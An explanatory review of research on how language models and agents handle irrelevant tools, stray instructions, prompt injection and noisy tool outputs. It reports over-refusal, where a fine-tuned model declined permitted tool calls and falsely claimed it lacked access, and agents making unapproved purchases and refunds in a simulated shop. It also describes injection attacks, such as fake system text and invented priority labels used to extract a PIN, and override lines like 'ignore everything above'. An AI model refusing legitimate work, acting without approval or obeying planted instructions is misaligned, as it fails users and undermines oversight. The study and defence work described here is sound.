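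Kovalenko and Redchych provide the most detailed evidence that training data are responsible, although their first fine-tuned model erred in the opposite direction. They built EffectWorld, a simulated office with 18 tools for email, calendars, contacts and tasks, and fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 5,976 examples from it and 15,001 from three public collections of tool-use data. The model's success on new office tasks rose from 53% to 99%, but its accuracy on BFCL's author-written prompts that need a call fell from 88.0% to 31.4%.

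The fine-tuned model had largely stopped using unfamiliar tools. On 400 simple Python prompts, the original model always made a call, while the fine-tuned model answered without one 374 times. In 255 of those answers, it wrote that it had no access to the tool on its list.

The problem came from the public data. About 780 examples from one collection, NVIDIA's Nemotron-Agentic, contained stock refusals such as "I don't have access to tools that...", and about 16% of all training examples opened without a call. The model generalised these refusals to almost any request that looked like a computation. The office tests did not reveal the problem because every task in them either needed a call or was plainly off topic. Irrelevance detection rose from 88.8% to 95.8%, which is expected of a model that refuses nearly everything.

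Kovalenko and Redchych then removed 1,751 public examples with stock refusals, limited how many examples could open without a call, and retrained the model from the start. Accuracy on the prompts that need a call recovered to 84.8%. But irrelevance detection fell to 75.0%, and the model wrongly called a tool on 60 of the 240 prompts that test it, compared with 27 before any fine-tuning.

They call the filtered data a "clean mix", meaning it has no refusals. The filtering also left the public part with only examples that contained a tool call, 14,999 in all. The office examples included requests that needed no tool, but none where a tool looked suitable and wasn't.

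Unlike the GSM-DC experiment on maths problems, this one includes a score from before training, so it shows that the fine-tuning made the model worse. The same recipe cut the irrelevance detection of the smaller Qwen3-1.7B from 81.2% to 35.4%. It made no real difference to Falcon3-3B, which had scored only 34.6% before training.

### Near misses

The obvious fix is to add examples in which the model should decline. Kovalenko and Redchych first replaced a tenth of the office tasks with ones that needed a tool missing from the list. For example, a request to cancel a meeting might come without the tool that deletes events. The correct answer was a short statement that the model couldn't do the task.

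It didn't work. The model declined the same number of the 240 prompts as before, and fewer of the user-contributed ones. Kovalenko and Redchych explain that the model had learned to respond to a missing tool, whereas BFCL's prompts always offer a function with a plausible name. The office tools were also much the same in every example, so the model may have learned to notice when a familiar tool was missing, which doesn't require judging whether an unfamiliar one fits.

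They next built examples of near misses, where the available tools match the topic of the request but can't do what it asks. They took public requests that had originally led to a call and replaced all their tools with one to three tools from other examples on similar topics. Some of the replacements might have worked by accident, so they gave each case to the original Qwen3-4B and kept only those it declined. It declined 3,831 of 6,000, and they added 1,500 of these to the training data, with the model's own answers.

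The last column of the table counts the purchases, cancellations and refunds that each model made without the customer's approval. It covers 547 tasks in a simulated online shop that none of the models had trained on.

| Training data | Correct calls | Irrelevance detection | Irrelevance detection, user prompts | Unapproved actions in shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 88.0% | 88.8% | 81.1% | 7 |
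| Unfiltered | 31.4% | 95.8% | 87.6% | 37 |
| Refusals removed | 84.8% | 75.0% | 74.4% | 24 |
| Refusals removed, missing tools added | 87.0% | 75.0% | 66.4% | 42 |
| Refusals removed, near misses added | 86.7% | 89.6% | 77.6% | 64 |

When the training data included near misses, the model declined more of the unsuitable requests without losing accuracy on the suitable ones. This is evidence of better judgement, not just greater reluctance to call tools. But the model only performed about as well as the original model had before this training. Since the original model generated the training answers, the near misses may have preserved an ability that the other data would have overwritten, rather than teaching a new one.

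The comparison between the two repairs isn't entirely fair, either. The missing-tool examples numbered about 600 and all came from one simulated office, while the 1,500 near misses covered a much wider range of tools, so some of the difference may come from the number and variety of examples. Each fine-tuned model in the table also comes from a single training run, and none of the models that Kovalenko and Redchych tested has more than 4 billion parameters.

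Adding the near misses to the training data also had a serious side effect. In the shop, the model's unapproved purchases, cancellations and refunds rose from 24 to 64, and its success at handling refunds for delivered orders fell from 86% to 5%. Kovalenko and Redchych suggest that the model learned to choose more sharply between calling a tool and declining, but became less likely to ask the customer first.

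Missing-tool examples also had side effects. They made Qwen3-4B less likely to reply to people who had never emailed, which was an improvement, but they reduced Falcon3-3B's tool calls from about six per shop task to almost none.

Models need good examples of declining, and penalising refusals does not replace them. In another experiment, Kovalenko and Redchych trained the model on pairs of responses, each with a correct call and a stock refusal, and penalised the refusal. Irrelevance detection fell to 36.2%, compared with 77.5% for a model given the same amount of extra training without the penalty.

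### Rewards and unnecessary calls

Models also call relevant tools that they don't need. Zeng and colleagues use "tool overuse" for both this and calls to irrelevant tools. They gave models a Python interpreter and school maths problems, and counted a problem as simple if a model solved it without the tool in at least four of eight attempts. Even on simple problems, the models made 0.93 calls on average.

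Giving the top-tier models the tool lowered their accuracy on these problems from 93.2% to 86.4%. Part of this drop is probably an artefact of choosing problems that the models had already solved without the tool, as in the test by Shi and colleagues.

Zeng and colleagues give a simple condition for when a call is worthwhile:

P(correct with tool) − P(correct without tool) > (λ ÷ R) × extra cost of the call

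Here R is the reward for a correct answer and λ is the weight that training gives to the resources a call uses, such as time. If training rewards only correct answers, λ is zero and so is the right-hand side. Then even a tiny improvement in the chance of success justifies a call.

Their experiments support this. During reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 2.2 rounds of tool calls per problem to 6.8. Zeng and colleagues then subtracted 0.05 from a correct solution's reward for each tool call it contained. In tests, this cut the 7-billion-parameter model's average from 5.1 rounds to 1.7 and a 32-billion-parameter model's from 2.8 to 1.1. Accuracy changed by about a point.

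This shows that rewards affect how often models use a suitable tool, but it doesn't explain why they call unsuitable ones. A mortgage calculator doesn't improve the odds of answering a question about compound interest correctly, so the condition for calling it isn't met, even if calls carry no penalty. To call it anyway, the model must also overestimate what the tool can do.

### When the details fit the tool

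One reason models overestimate a tool is that the request includes a value for every parameter. Suppose a user wants to know whether a Spider-Man game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation Store, and the only available tool checks Nintendo Switch games. The request supplies values for the tool's two parameters, `game_title` and `region`, so the model can write a well-formed call even though the tool can't check the PlayStation Store.

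*Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this structural alignment bias. The researchers built 5,050 pairs of requests and tools like this one, in which the tool never suited the request, and tested five models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. When they paired requests with tools at random, the models started a call at most 0.16% of the time. When the request's details fitted the tool's parameters, the models did so 10.5% to 41.9% of the time. The rate rose as the researchers added matching details and parameters, reaching 90.4% in the worst case.

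To test whether the fit between the request and the tool's parameters caused the wrong calls, they changed one parameter and left the request alone. In the Spider-Man example, they replaced region with include_dlc, which sets whether to include downloadable extras. "Canadian" then matched no parameter, and the request gave no value for include_dlc. Substitutions like this reduced wrong calls by 58% in Qwen3-8B and 83% in Watt-Tool.

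A missing value is a good reason not to call even a suitable tool, so that change does not test the effect of fit alone. Removing a parameter leaves no value missing, and it also reduced wrong calls. The degree of fit therefore does seem to influence whether the model calls the tool, although the tool is equally useless in every version.

Liu and colleagues argue that earlier tests overestimated models because they mostly paired requests with random tools. That is a fair criticism of random pairing, but BFCL's irrelevance prompts can't all be that easy. In tests by Guo and colleagues, Qwen3-8B called a tool on about 29% of them, which means many must include a tool that seems to fit the request.

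The bias may come from pretraining, from fine-tuning on tool use or from both, and Liu and colleagues don't try to settle which. Fine-tuning can evidently make a large difference to the bias, whatever its origin. ToolACE-2.5-8B and Watt-Tool-8B were fine-tuned from the same Llama model, but the first made wrong calls on 40.7% of the matching pairs and the second on only 10.5%.

Liu and colleagues found that some attention links inside the models pushed them towards declining and others towards calling a tool. Strengthening the first set and weakening the second reduced wrong calls by an average of 46 percentage points, compared with 11 points for a prompt telling the model to decline if no tool was suitable. Scores on a general test of tool use changed by at most 4 points. The adjustment also worked on kinds of tool that the researchers hadn't used to find the links.

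Names can also mislead a model. Lin and colleagues replaced the names of functions and parameters with random strings but kept the descriptions, which contained all the information needed. The accuracy of a small xLAM model dropped sharply, so it had apparently been relying on the names. Hammer was trained on data with randomised names for this reason, and its accuracy dropped much less in the same test.

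### Irrelevant functions in longer tasks

A similar effect appears when some of the functions are necessary and others aren't. *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues, 2025) generates puzzles from functions with meaningless names such as func_yep. Each function takes certain types of value and returns a number, which may be the input to another function. The model has to work out which functions to call and in what order to find a target value. If it supplies a wrong input, it gets a wrong number with no warning.

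Maekawa and colleagues added two kinds of irrelevant function. Connected functions could take the output of a necessary function but did not help fulfill the request, while unconnected functions shared no inputs or outputs with the necessary ones. Connected functions did more harm than unconnected ones in most of the seven models. In one failed run, GPT-5 called a connected function and passed its output to a necessary one, although it had already obtained the correct value elsewhere.

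Unconnected functions made Gemini-2.5-Pro worse, but GPT-5 did better with them than with no irrelevant functions. The researchers suggest that the extra functions may have led GPT-5 to plan its calls more carefully. GPT-5's improvement could also be due to chance, because their design allows only about 115 attempts per model without irrelevant functions.

Besides irrelevant functions, the number of functions a puzzle needed also affected success. Across all conditions, GPT-5 solved 72.5% of puzzles that needed five functions and 15.0% of those that needed twenty. In every model, most faulty calls used a value the model hadn't yet obtained. When Maekawa and colleagues had each function's output repeat all the values found so far, GPT-5's success on five-function puzzles rose from 62.5% to 81.3%, even though most of those puzzles still included connected functions.

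## Why do models obey text that nobody meant as an instruction?

Suppose someone copies a report from a web page and asks a model to translate it into English. The copied text includes a button label from the page, "Output as JSON" (a format that programs use to exchange data). The user wants an ordinary English report, but the model returns the translation as JSON.

The label is a stray instruction, meaning harmless text in a document or tool output that reads like a command but wasn't addressed to the model. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives other examples, such as an editor's note to revise a paragraph or a side remark in an email. Unlike an irrelevant fact, which can lead a model to the wrong answer, a stray instruction can change the task itself.

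### One sequence for everything

A language model asked to translate a document receives the request and the document in the same sequence of tokens, so it can mistake text in the document for an instruction. An ordinary translation program can't, because a programmer wrote its commands in advance and the document only supplies words to translate. The chat template marks where the user's message begins, but the markers are tokens too, and the model has to learn what they mean. If the user pastes the document into the same message as the request, there may be no marker between them.

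Training on clean prompts does not teach a model to distinguish the user's request from other commands in its context. The model could learn to follow only the user's request or to follow any command it finds. If the user's request is the only command in each training example, both rules produce the same responses, so training does not favor the first. Su and colleagues note that most work on instruction tuning assumes a clean separation between the instruction and the text it applies to.

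This is the same argument as the GSM8K one, where using every number in a problem never causes a mistake, and it needs the same kind of evidence. Su and colleagues blame supervised fine-tuning for blurring the boundary, but they didn't compare models fine-tuned on data with and without stray instructions.

Which text a model should treat as an instruction also depends on what the user wants. Someone who pastes in a draft and asks the model to make the editor's changes wants it to follow commands in the document. A model that ignored every command outside the user's own words could not do this task.

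### Three stray instructions in every text

Su and colleagues built a benchmark called DistractionIF. Each test combines one task with a text of roughly 500 Chinese characters or the equivalent. The 13 kinds of task include translating, polishing, extracting names and dates, and writing code. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the texts and inserted three stray instructions into each, chosen at random from a pool. Su and colleagues report a pool of over 40 instructions, although their appendix lists 38. Most of the instructions concern format, length or style, such as using no punctuation, writing a poem or explaining things to a child.

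One text is an email about a failed software deployment, from which the model must extract the people, places, times and events. Below the incident log, one colleague asks for lines of at most 15 characters to fit a phone screen. Another reminds anyone writing Python scripts to follow a style guide, and a manager asks for the weekly summary as a numbered list. The model should ignore all three remarks.

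The benchmark uses three layouts. In the first, the task and the text are in the same message. In the second, the user sends the text, the model acknowledges it, and the user then gives the task. In the third, the task is in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and the user's message contains only the text.

A response passes only if it meets five criteria: it does the task, ignores each of the three stray instructions and keeps the right format. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the responses. The all-or-nothing rule makes modest weaknesses look large. If the criteria were independent, a model that met each one 90% of the time would pass only 59% of the tests.

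Without reasoning, the smallest model in Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 0.6 billion parameters, passed 65.97% of the tests, averaged over the three layouts. The largest, with 235 billion, passed 37.6%. Leading commercial models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro generally did better, but none was fully robust.

Reasoning before answering made the dense Qwen3 models worse, up to the largest at 32 billion parameters. Dense models use all their parameters for every token. Reasoning helped all three of the family's mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Su and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps once a model is large enough and has this design. But the smallest of the three has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion at a time, so it is smaller than the 32-billion dense model by either count. Size therefore can't explain why reasoning helped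 it and hurt the dense model. The cause might be the design or a difference in training.

### Do larger models really do worse?

Su and colleagues call their main finding an "inverse scaling law", meaning that performance falls as models grow. The 28-point drop is hard to attribute to chance, but it comes from one family of models. The study's models from other developers don't form a similar series of sizes.

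Even within Qwen3, the fall may not be steady. Qwen3-8B averaged about 59% before the extra training described below. If that score was also measured without reasoning, the average fell by about 7 points between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters and by more than 21 points between 8 and 235 billion. Qwen3 switches from dense to mixture-of-experts models within the second range, so the design may account for some of the loss. Su and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't separate the effects of size and design, because no dense Qwen3 model is as large as the 235-billion-parameter one.

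The scoring rule also magnifies the drop. If the five criteria were independent and equally hard, the smallest model would meet each one about 92% of the time and the largest about 82%.

A more serious problem is that Su and colleagues don't report scores on the same texts without the stray instructions, so we can't calculate a robustness gap. Some failures may be coincidences. For example, the model answer to the deployment email is in JSON, although the user didn't request it. If a test included a stray instruction to use JSON, a model that would have used JSON anyway would fail. Larger models may well have stronger formatting habits, and only a clean version of each test would show whether this matters.

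Relying on models to write and judge the tests is less worrying. The researchers checked the criteria for every test and corrected about 2% of them. They also reviewed 200 of GPT-4o's judgements for each of several models and found few disagreements, although they don't give a rate. The judge's mistakes probably didn't cause the whole 28-point drop. But the generated texts aren't a sample of real documents. The researchers prompted Gemini to write remarks that people would "subconsciously want to follow", and each text of a few hundred words contains three. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how often stray instructions cause trouble in ordinary use.

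On NoisyBench, Lee and colleagues found the opposite trend in the same family, with larger Qwen3 models generally more robust to distractors. Both results could be right, because larger models are probably better at noticing when a casual remark implies a request. This helps when the user makes the remark but hurts when the remark is left over in a document. An unrelated Wikipedia page doesn't imply any request. If so, a model can become better at ignoring irrelevant facts and worse at ignoring irrelevant requests, although Su and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly.

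### How likely the model finds each response

To look for a cause, Su and colleagues measured how probable the Qwen3 models found correct and distracted responses. They used perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p)

Here N is the number of tokens in the response, and p is the probability the model gave to each token in turn. A perplexity of 4 means the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

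The researchers took 131 of Qwen3-235B's worst failures in the single-message layout. They calculated six smaller models' perplexity on those failed responses and on Gemini's correct ones. They call the perplexity of the failed responses divided by that of the correct ones the robustness margin ratio.

| Model | Correct response | Distracted response | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 5.33 | 11.96 | 2.24 |
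| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.98 | 15.27 | 2.55 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.85 | 8.77 | 1.81 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.00 | 5.80 | 1.45 |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.37 | 4.46 | 1.32 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.85 | 3.69 | 1.30 |

Su and colleagues conclude that larger models hardly distinguish distracted responses from correct ones, and that this causes the fall in scores. However, Qwen3-235B wrote all the distracted responses. The larger Qwen3 models may find these responses more predictable because their own writing is more like Qwen3-235B's, whether or not the responses follow a stray instruction.

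A ratio of 1.30 also compounds with every token. If both responses were 100 tokens long, Qwen3-32B would be 1.3^100, or about 250 billion, times as likely to produce the correct one. It can still fail often, because the ratio compares only one correct response with one incorrect response, out of a huge number of possible responses. The ratio therefore isn't a good measure of how likely a model is to be distracted.

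### Training a model to ignore them

Su and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on 2,000 new tests, all in the single-message layout. They used a form of reinforcement learning that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. A response earned a fifth of the full reward for each criterion it met.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Task and text in one message | 54.0 | 66.0 |
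| Text first, task later | 63.4 | 66.3 |
| Task in system prompt | 60.0 | 75.5 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 28.6 | 29.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 82.1 | 83.0 |

After a small amount of training, the largest gain was 15.5 points, in a layout that the training didn't include. The model followed users' instructions as well as before, so the gain didn't come from a general drop in obedience.

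The training raised the robustness margin ratio only from 1.45 to 1.51, but the model's average score rose to about 69%, slightly above that of Qwen3-0.6B, whose ratio is 2.24. This is another reason to doubt that the ratio explains the scores.

What the model learned is less clear. The training and test texts came from the same pipeline, and their stray instructions came from the same pool, so the model may have learned to recognise how Gemini writes them. Training also rewarded the model for doing the task and getting the format right, which could have improved its scores without changing how it treats stray instructions. Training another copy on the same tasks without the stray instructions would have shown how much those rewards contributed.

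Su and colleagues also didn't test requests where the user wants the model to act on comments in the text. In tool-use experiments, Kovalenko and Redchych found that training a model to decline unsuitable calls had drawbacks that the original tests missed. Similarly, a model rewarded for ignoring every remark in a document could start ignoring remarks the user has asked it to follow, and IFEval and IFBench might not reveal this.

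### When someone plants the instruction

In prompt injection, an attacker deliberately gives the model an instruction. In a direct attack, the user tries to override the developer's instructions. An attack is indirect when it reaches the model through outside material, such as the emails, documents and code repositories that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in their account of a large public competition.

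A model that falls for an indirect attack makes the same mistake as one that returns JSON because of a button label: it treats part of its material as a command. The consequences differ, since the attacker may want the agent to leak private data or transfer money. More importantly for testing, an attacker can see what failed and try something else. If each attempt has probability p of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

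1 − (1 − p)^n

An attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. Real attackers can do better by learning from each failure, whereas stray text, such as a button label, doesn't change in response to the model's behavior. The average failure rate is therefore a reasonable guide to the harm from stray instructions, but the worst case matters much more for attacks.

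In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about public attack competitions run by the security company Gray Swan, Zou reported a 100% success rate against agents from ten leading laboratories. Those agents used older models, and only about one chat in 25 led to a violation. Zou argued that fixed tests create a false sense of security because their attacks don't adapt to the model.

### Ranking the sources of instructions

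Many developers try to solve the problem by training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of instruction sources. In *Hierarchical Alignment* (2026), the system prompt comes first, then the user, then documents, tools and chat history. If the system prompt requires JSON and the user asks for plain text, the model should return JSON. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) describes prompt injection as a failure of this ranking, in which a low-priority source makes the model violate a higher-priority instruction.

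Training usually includes examples where two sources conflict. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) used Claude 4 Sonnet to rewrite half of the user prompts so that they conflicted with the system prompt, then used reinforcement learning to teach a model to reason about which instruction takes priority. The prompts without conflicts also matter, because a model trained only on conflicts could learn to disregard users in general.

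*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) uses pairs of conflicting instructions for processing a text, which might ask for two incompatible changes to it. A program writes the correct response to each instruction. Swapping the system and user instructions gives a second example, in which the other response is correct. The model can't tell the two examples apart by the wording of the instructions, so it has to learn to go by where each instruction came from.

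Attackers can also label their own text as high priority. One attack in *IH-Challenge* (2026), an OpenAI training dataset, tries to extract a secret PIN with text that imitates system instructions and includes invented priority numbers. A model needs to learn to ignore such labels and judge a message's priority only by its actual source.

OpenAI reports that after this kind of training, GPT-5 Mini's score on conflicts between the system prompt and the user rose from 0.84 to 0.95, while its score on conflicts between the system prompt and the developer's instructions stayed at 0.86. The model did as well as before on difficult science and maths questions, but its win rate in chat against an older model fell from 0.71 to 0.66, and a score for how much people liked its responses fell from 0.46 to 0.40. OpenAI lists these results under the heading "No capability regressions", which is fair for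 science and maths but overstates the chat results.

Telling a model which sources of instructions take priority doesn't seem to be enough. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) summarises tests with four sources of instructions. Performance dropped sharply when the sources conflicted, and stating their ranking in the prompt helped little.

### Conflicts and compatible commands

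Ranking instructions by priority also doesn't rule out stray instructions that are compatible with the task. In the original 2024 method, Wallace and colleagues trained models to ignore lower-priority instructions that conflicted with higher-priority ones but to follow compatible ones. A translation can be in JSON, so "output as JSON" doesn't conflict with "translate this report", and on a literal reading of the hierarchy, the model that returned JSON did nothing wrong.

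Separating instructions from data closes this gap, because text in a document then has no authority unless the user gives it some. Researchers measure this separation with the SEP score, which *ASIDE* (2025) uses to test a change to the model's architecture. The test uses 9,160 pairs of instructions and data, and researchers add an unrelated instruction, called a probe, to one part of each pair. A model scores well if it carries out probes placed among the instructions but not those placed in the data. A model that ignored every probe would score badly, whereas it could pass BFCL's irrelevance prompts by doing nothing.

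*ASIDE* and a related method, Instructional Segment Embedding, both build the separation into the model. An ordinary model sees a marker at the start of a message and has to keep track of which text it applies to. Instructional Segment Embedding instead adds a learned signal to every token that shows whether it came from the system prompt, the user or the data. This still requires correct labels. If a user pastes a document and a request into the same box, the software may label both as coming from the user.

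### How well current models resist attacks

OpenAI's recent models are much better at resisting injected instructions. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks in OpenAI's own tests, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. Astra scored 99.99% on direct attacks.

OpenAI's GPT-Red evaluations may overstate Astra's resistance to attacks, because OpenAI also trained Astra against attacks from GPT-Red, its automated attacker. Gray Swan's external test is more informative. On 1,810 attacks selected from its competitions, the estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the attacks came from competitions held by April 2026, so nobody had adapted them to Astra.

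In another test, OpenAI gave agents a browsing task and access to a simulated message board, which contained instructions to do things like disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of runs. Astra sometimes interacted with the board but never followed the instructions.

Anthropic's models have improved too. According to The Decoder, no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, though with a sample of that size the true success rate could still be around 2%. In Gray Swan's general test, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 2.8% for Claude Fable 5, compared with 5.5% for the older Opus 4.8. OpenAI may have reported results for a different selection of attacks, so these figures don't establish that Claude is more robust than Astra. Both companies have since released newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

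The available evidence on Google's Gemini 4 comes from PromptArmor, a company that sells AI security. PromptArmor describes *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark of long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, as the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. If that is correct, the model resisted the attacks in every other known benchmark but can still be attacked successfully.

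OpenAI's results also give mixed evidence on whether larger models are worse at this. In August, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported that indirect attacks on three GPT-5.6 models succeeded 3.77% of the time for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Sol was also the best of the three at answering medical questions and Luna the worst, so the more capable models were slightly more vulnerable. But Astra is more capable than any of them and failed far less often, so OpenAI's training seems to have outweighed any effect of capability.

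### Does resisting one help with the other?

In both problems the model treats material as a command, so learning a general rule about where commands come from should help with both. But training could teach something narrower. A model trained on attacks may learn to recognise only malicious requests, and still act on a harmless request for JSON. A model that learns to ignore casual remarks about formatting may also still obey an attacker who keeps changing the wording.

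There is some support for a general rule. OpenAI reports that better adherence to the instruction hierarchy also makes models more robust to prompt injection, even though hierarchy training mostly uses conflicts between the system prompt, the developer and the user. This is evidence that training on one kind of conflict helps with another, but it doesn't show that the same training helps when a stray instruction doesn't conflict with the request, such as a button label in a translation.

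*Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2025) studies a case between the two, where an attacker adds a distracting task along with a hidden instruction. The test covers the model's reasoning as well as its answer. A model that notices the hidden instruction and dismisses it doesn't count as distracted. This is sensible because a model has to read an instruction before it can reject it.

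DistractionIF isn't entirely free of injection. Five of the 38 stray instructions in its appendix are written to override the task, for example by claiming the highest priority or telling the reader to ignore everything above. If the random choice gave each instruction an equal chance, about 35% of the texts would contain at least one of these five. In one text, the task is to continue a story about a lighthouse keeper, and a fake system log in the middle reports a failure and a reset. These lines are much cruder than what a determined attacker would write, but they are closer to injection than to an editor's note.

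Su and colleagues didn't test their trained model on prompt injection, but their existing results could partly answer the question if they reported scores before and after training separately for the override attempts and the formatting remarks. Similar gains on both would suggest that the model had learned something more general than which remarks to ignore. The system cards can't answer the other half of the question because their injection tests measure harmful or unauthorised actions, so an agent that returned a translation in JSON because of a button label would pass.

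## What do noisy tool outputs and stray documents do to agents?

An agent builds much of its own context as it works. Suppose a passenger asks an airline's AI agent how many suitcases they can bring. The agent looks up the reservation in the booking software, perhaps searches the airline's rules, and then answers. The results of these steps can contain irrelevant text, and usually nobody checks them before the agent reads them. An agent therefore reads more unchecked text when a task takes more steps.

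An agent also has to treat tool outputs as evidence. A model can check a strange document about Germany's capital against what it learned in training, but it has never seen a particular passenger's booking, so it has little to compare an odd result with. Whatever the agent writes usually stays in its context, so a mistake at one step becomes part of what it reads at the next.

### Small risks over many steps

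Suppose that irrelevant text has a 2% chance of diverting an agent at each step. The chance that this happens at least once in 50 steps is:

1 − (1 − 0.02)^50 ≈ 0.64

An agent that stays on track at 98% of steps would therefore go wrong in nearly two thirds of 50-step tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find how many steps, H, a model can take before its chance of a perfect run falls to s, if it gets each step right with probability p:

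H ≈ ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

If a model gets each step right 98% of the time, its chance of a perfect run falls to one half after about 34 steps. At 99% it takes about 69 steps, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task the model can manage.

The calculation assumes that every step has the same independent risk of error and that the agent never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues make these assumptions only for illustration, and neither holds in practice.

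Diversions tend to cluster, because a tempting distractor may stay in one task's context for many steps and be absent from another's. If half of all tasks had a 4% risk per step and the other half had none, the average risk would still be 2%, but only about 44% of tasks would go wrong. But if the risk grows as the context fills up, the share of tasks that go wrong could be higher than 64%.

Agents can also recover, for example by noticing that they have opened the wrong file and going back. But a mistake can make further mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues showed this by having models keep a running total. They gave each model a list of words with a number for each, then named a word at each turn for the model to add its number to the total. They rewrote the earlier turns to make a chosen share of the model's past answers wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate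 the model was at turn 100. They scored each turn only on whether the model updated the previous total correctly, so an earlier mistake did not automatically make later answers wrong.

Larger models were no less affected, but models that reasoned before answering were mostly unaffected. This is encouraging for current agents, although keeping a running sum is much tidier than most of the work agents do.

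Irrelevant text can also cause a mistake that outlasts the text. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, a list of 400 records, one per message. The model's tasks for each record included adding two numbers and writing how many records it had processed so far. Without inserted text, the count was right at all 8,000 steps of the 20 runs. When Serval put a block of irrelevant prose and fake record codes before each step, the count went wrong in every run, and about 63% of answers contained a wrong count. The model processed individual records no less accurately, with error rates of 0.77% without the block and 0.58% with it.

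Serval removed each irrelevant block from the history after the step, but the wrong count stayed. In another test, the only change was a single past count set 10 too high. In all 20 runs the model carried on from the wrong number and never corrected it. When each later message began with a reminder of the right count, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps.

A wrong count affects every later record, while a wrong sum affects only one. An average error rate per step is therefore a poor guide to how an agent will do on a long task unless it separates these errors. The experiment doesn't show that irrelevance caused the errors, though. A list of the codes seen so far, which was useful for spotting duplicates, also broke the count in all 20 runs. Any long block of text between one count and the next may have the same effect.

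### Noisy users and noisy tools

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, measured the effect of noise on more realistic tasks. They added noise to τ²-bench and VitaBench, two benchmarks of customer-service and everyday tasks, and to search questions that require combining facts from several sources. They tested two dozen models, including GPT-5.2, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, some both with and without reasoning.

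The user noise came in five kinds: making vague requests, contradicting themselves, giving unnecessary detail, drifting off topic and testing the agent's limits. For example, a passenger asking about suitcases might also ask whether airlines serve meals on long flights. The tool noise also came in five kinds, including failed calls and outputs padded with useless data.

Noise lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 20.8%, with drops of 24.1% on VitaBench, 21.2% on τ²-bench and 16.8% on the search questions. These appear to be relative drops, not percentage points, because the average score on the search questions fell only from about 36% to 29%.

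The researchers took the kinds of noise from logs of real conversations, but had a language model write the noise itself. They tuned the model's prompt to hurt a strong agent as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable, so the 20.8% figure is a poor estimate of what an agent loses in ordinary use.

Wang and colleagues report that tool noise does much more harm than user noise. On τ²-bench, the average score was about 64% on clean tasks, 56% with user noise and 42% with tool noise. The difference was small on VitaBench, where the averages were about 41%, 33% and 32%. They say tool noise is worse because a model can use its knowledge of language to work out what a clumsy request means, but can't work out the contents of a booking that a tool failed to return. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) supports the finding about tools. Across 15,456 test cases, agents with high clean scores did much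 worse when something went wrong, especially in a tool's output.

### Padding is not the same as failure

Most of these kinds of noise are faults rather than distractors, and only the padding is plainly irrelevant. The appendix gives separate scores for each kind, and the table shows the averages for 16 models in a simulated shop and a delivery service. The examples come from the suitcase question, whose correct answer is one bag.

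| Tool output | Example | Shop | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Economy ticket, one bag | 72.0 | 48.1 |
| Irrelevant padding | One bag, among timestamps and log numbers | 64.8 | 46.5 |
| Misleading note | One bag, and a note that passengers on similar routes can often bring more | 51.9 | 45.6 |
| False facts | First-class ticket, three bags | 47.7 | 41.7 |
| Missing data | One bag, but no cabin class | 38.8 | 43.1 |
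| Failed call | "Service unavailable" | 31.7 | 20.7 |

In *AgentNoiseBench*, padding lowered scores by about 7 points in the shop and less than 2 in the delivery service, while failed tool calls lowered them by 40 and 27. Most of the loss therefore comes from tools that break or return bad data, and an agent trained to ignore irrelevant text would still have most of these problems.

The misleading note is harder to classify. Other passengers' luggage has no bearing on this reservation, so the note works much like a hard negative, and in the shop such notes lowered scores by 20 points. In tests of single answers, too, irrelevant text usually does more harm when it looks relevant than when it is obviously irrelevant.

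The appendix also has scores for an airline and for in-store services, but their padding results look like copying errors. For in-store services, each of the 16 models scores the same with padding as without it, to the decimal place. For the airline, 15 of the 16 scores with padded tool outputs are identical to those with padded user requests.

For most models, noise in the middle of a task did more harm than noise near the start or the end. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents are more cautious at first and have fewer choices left by the end, but they didn't test this.

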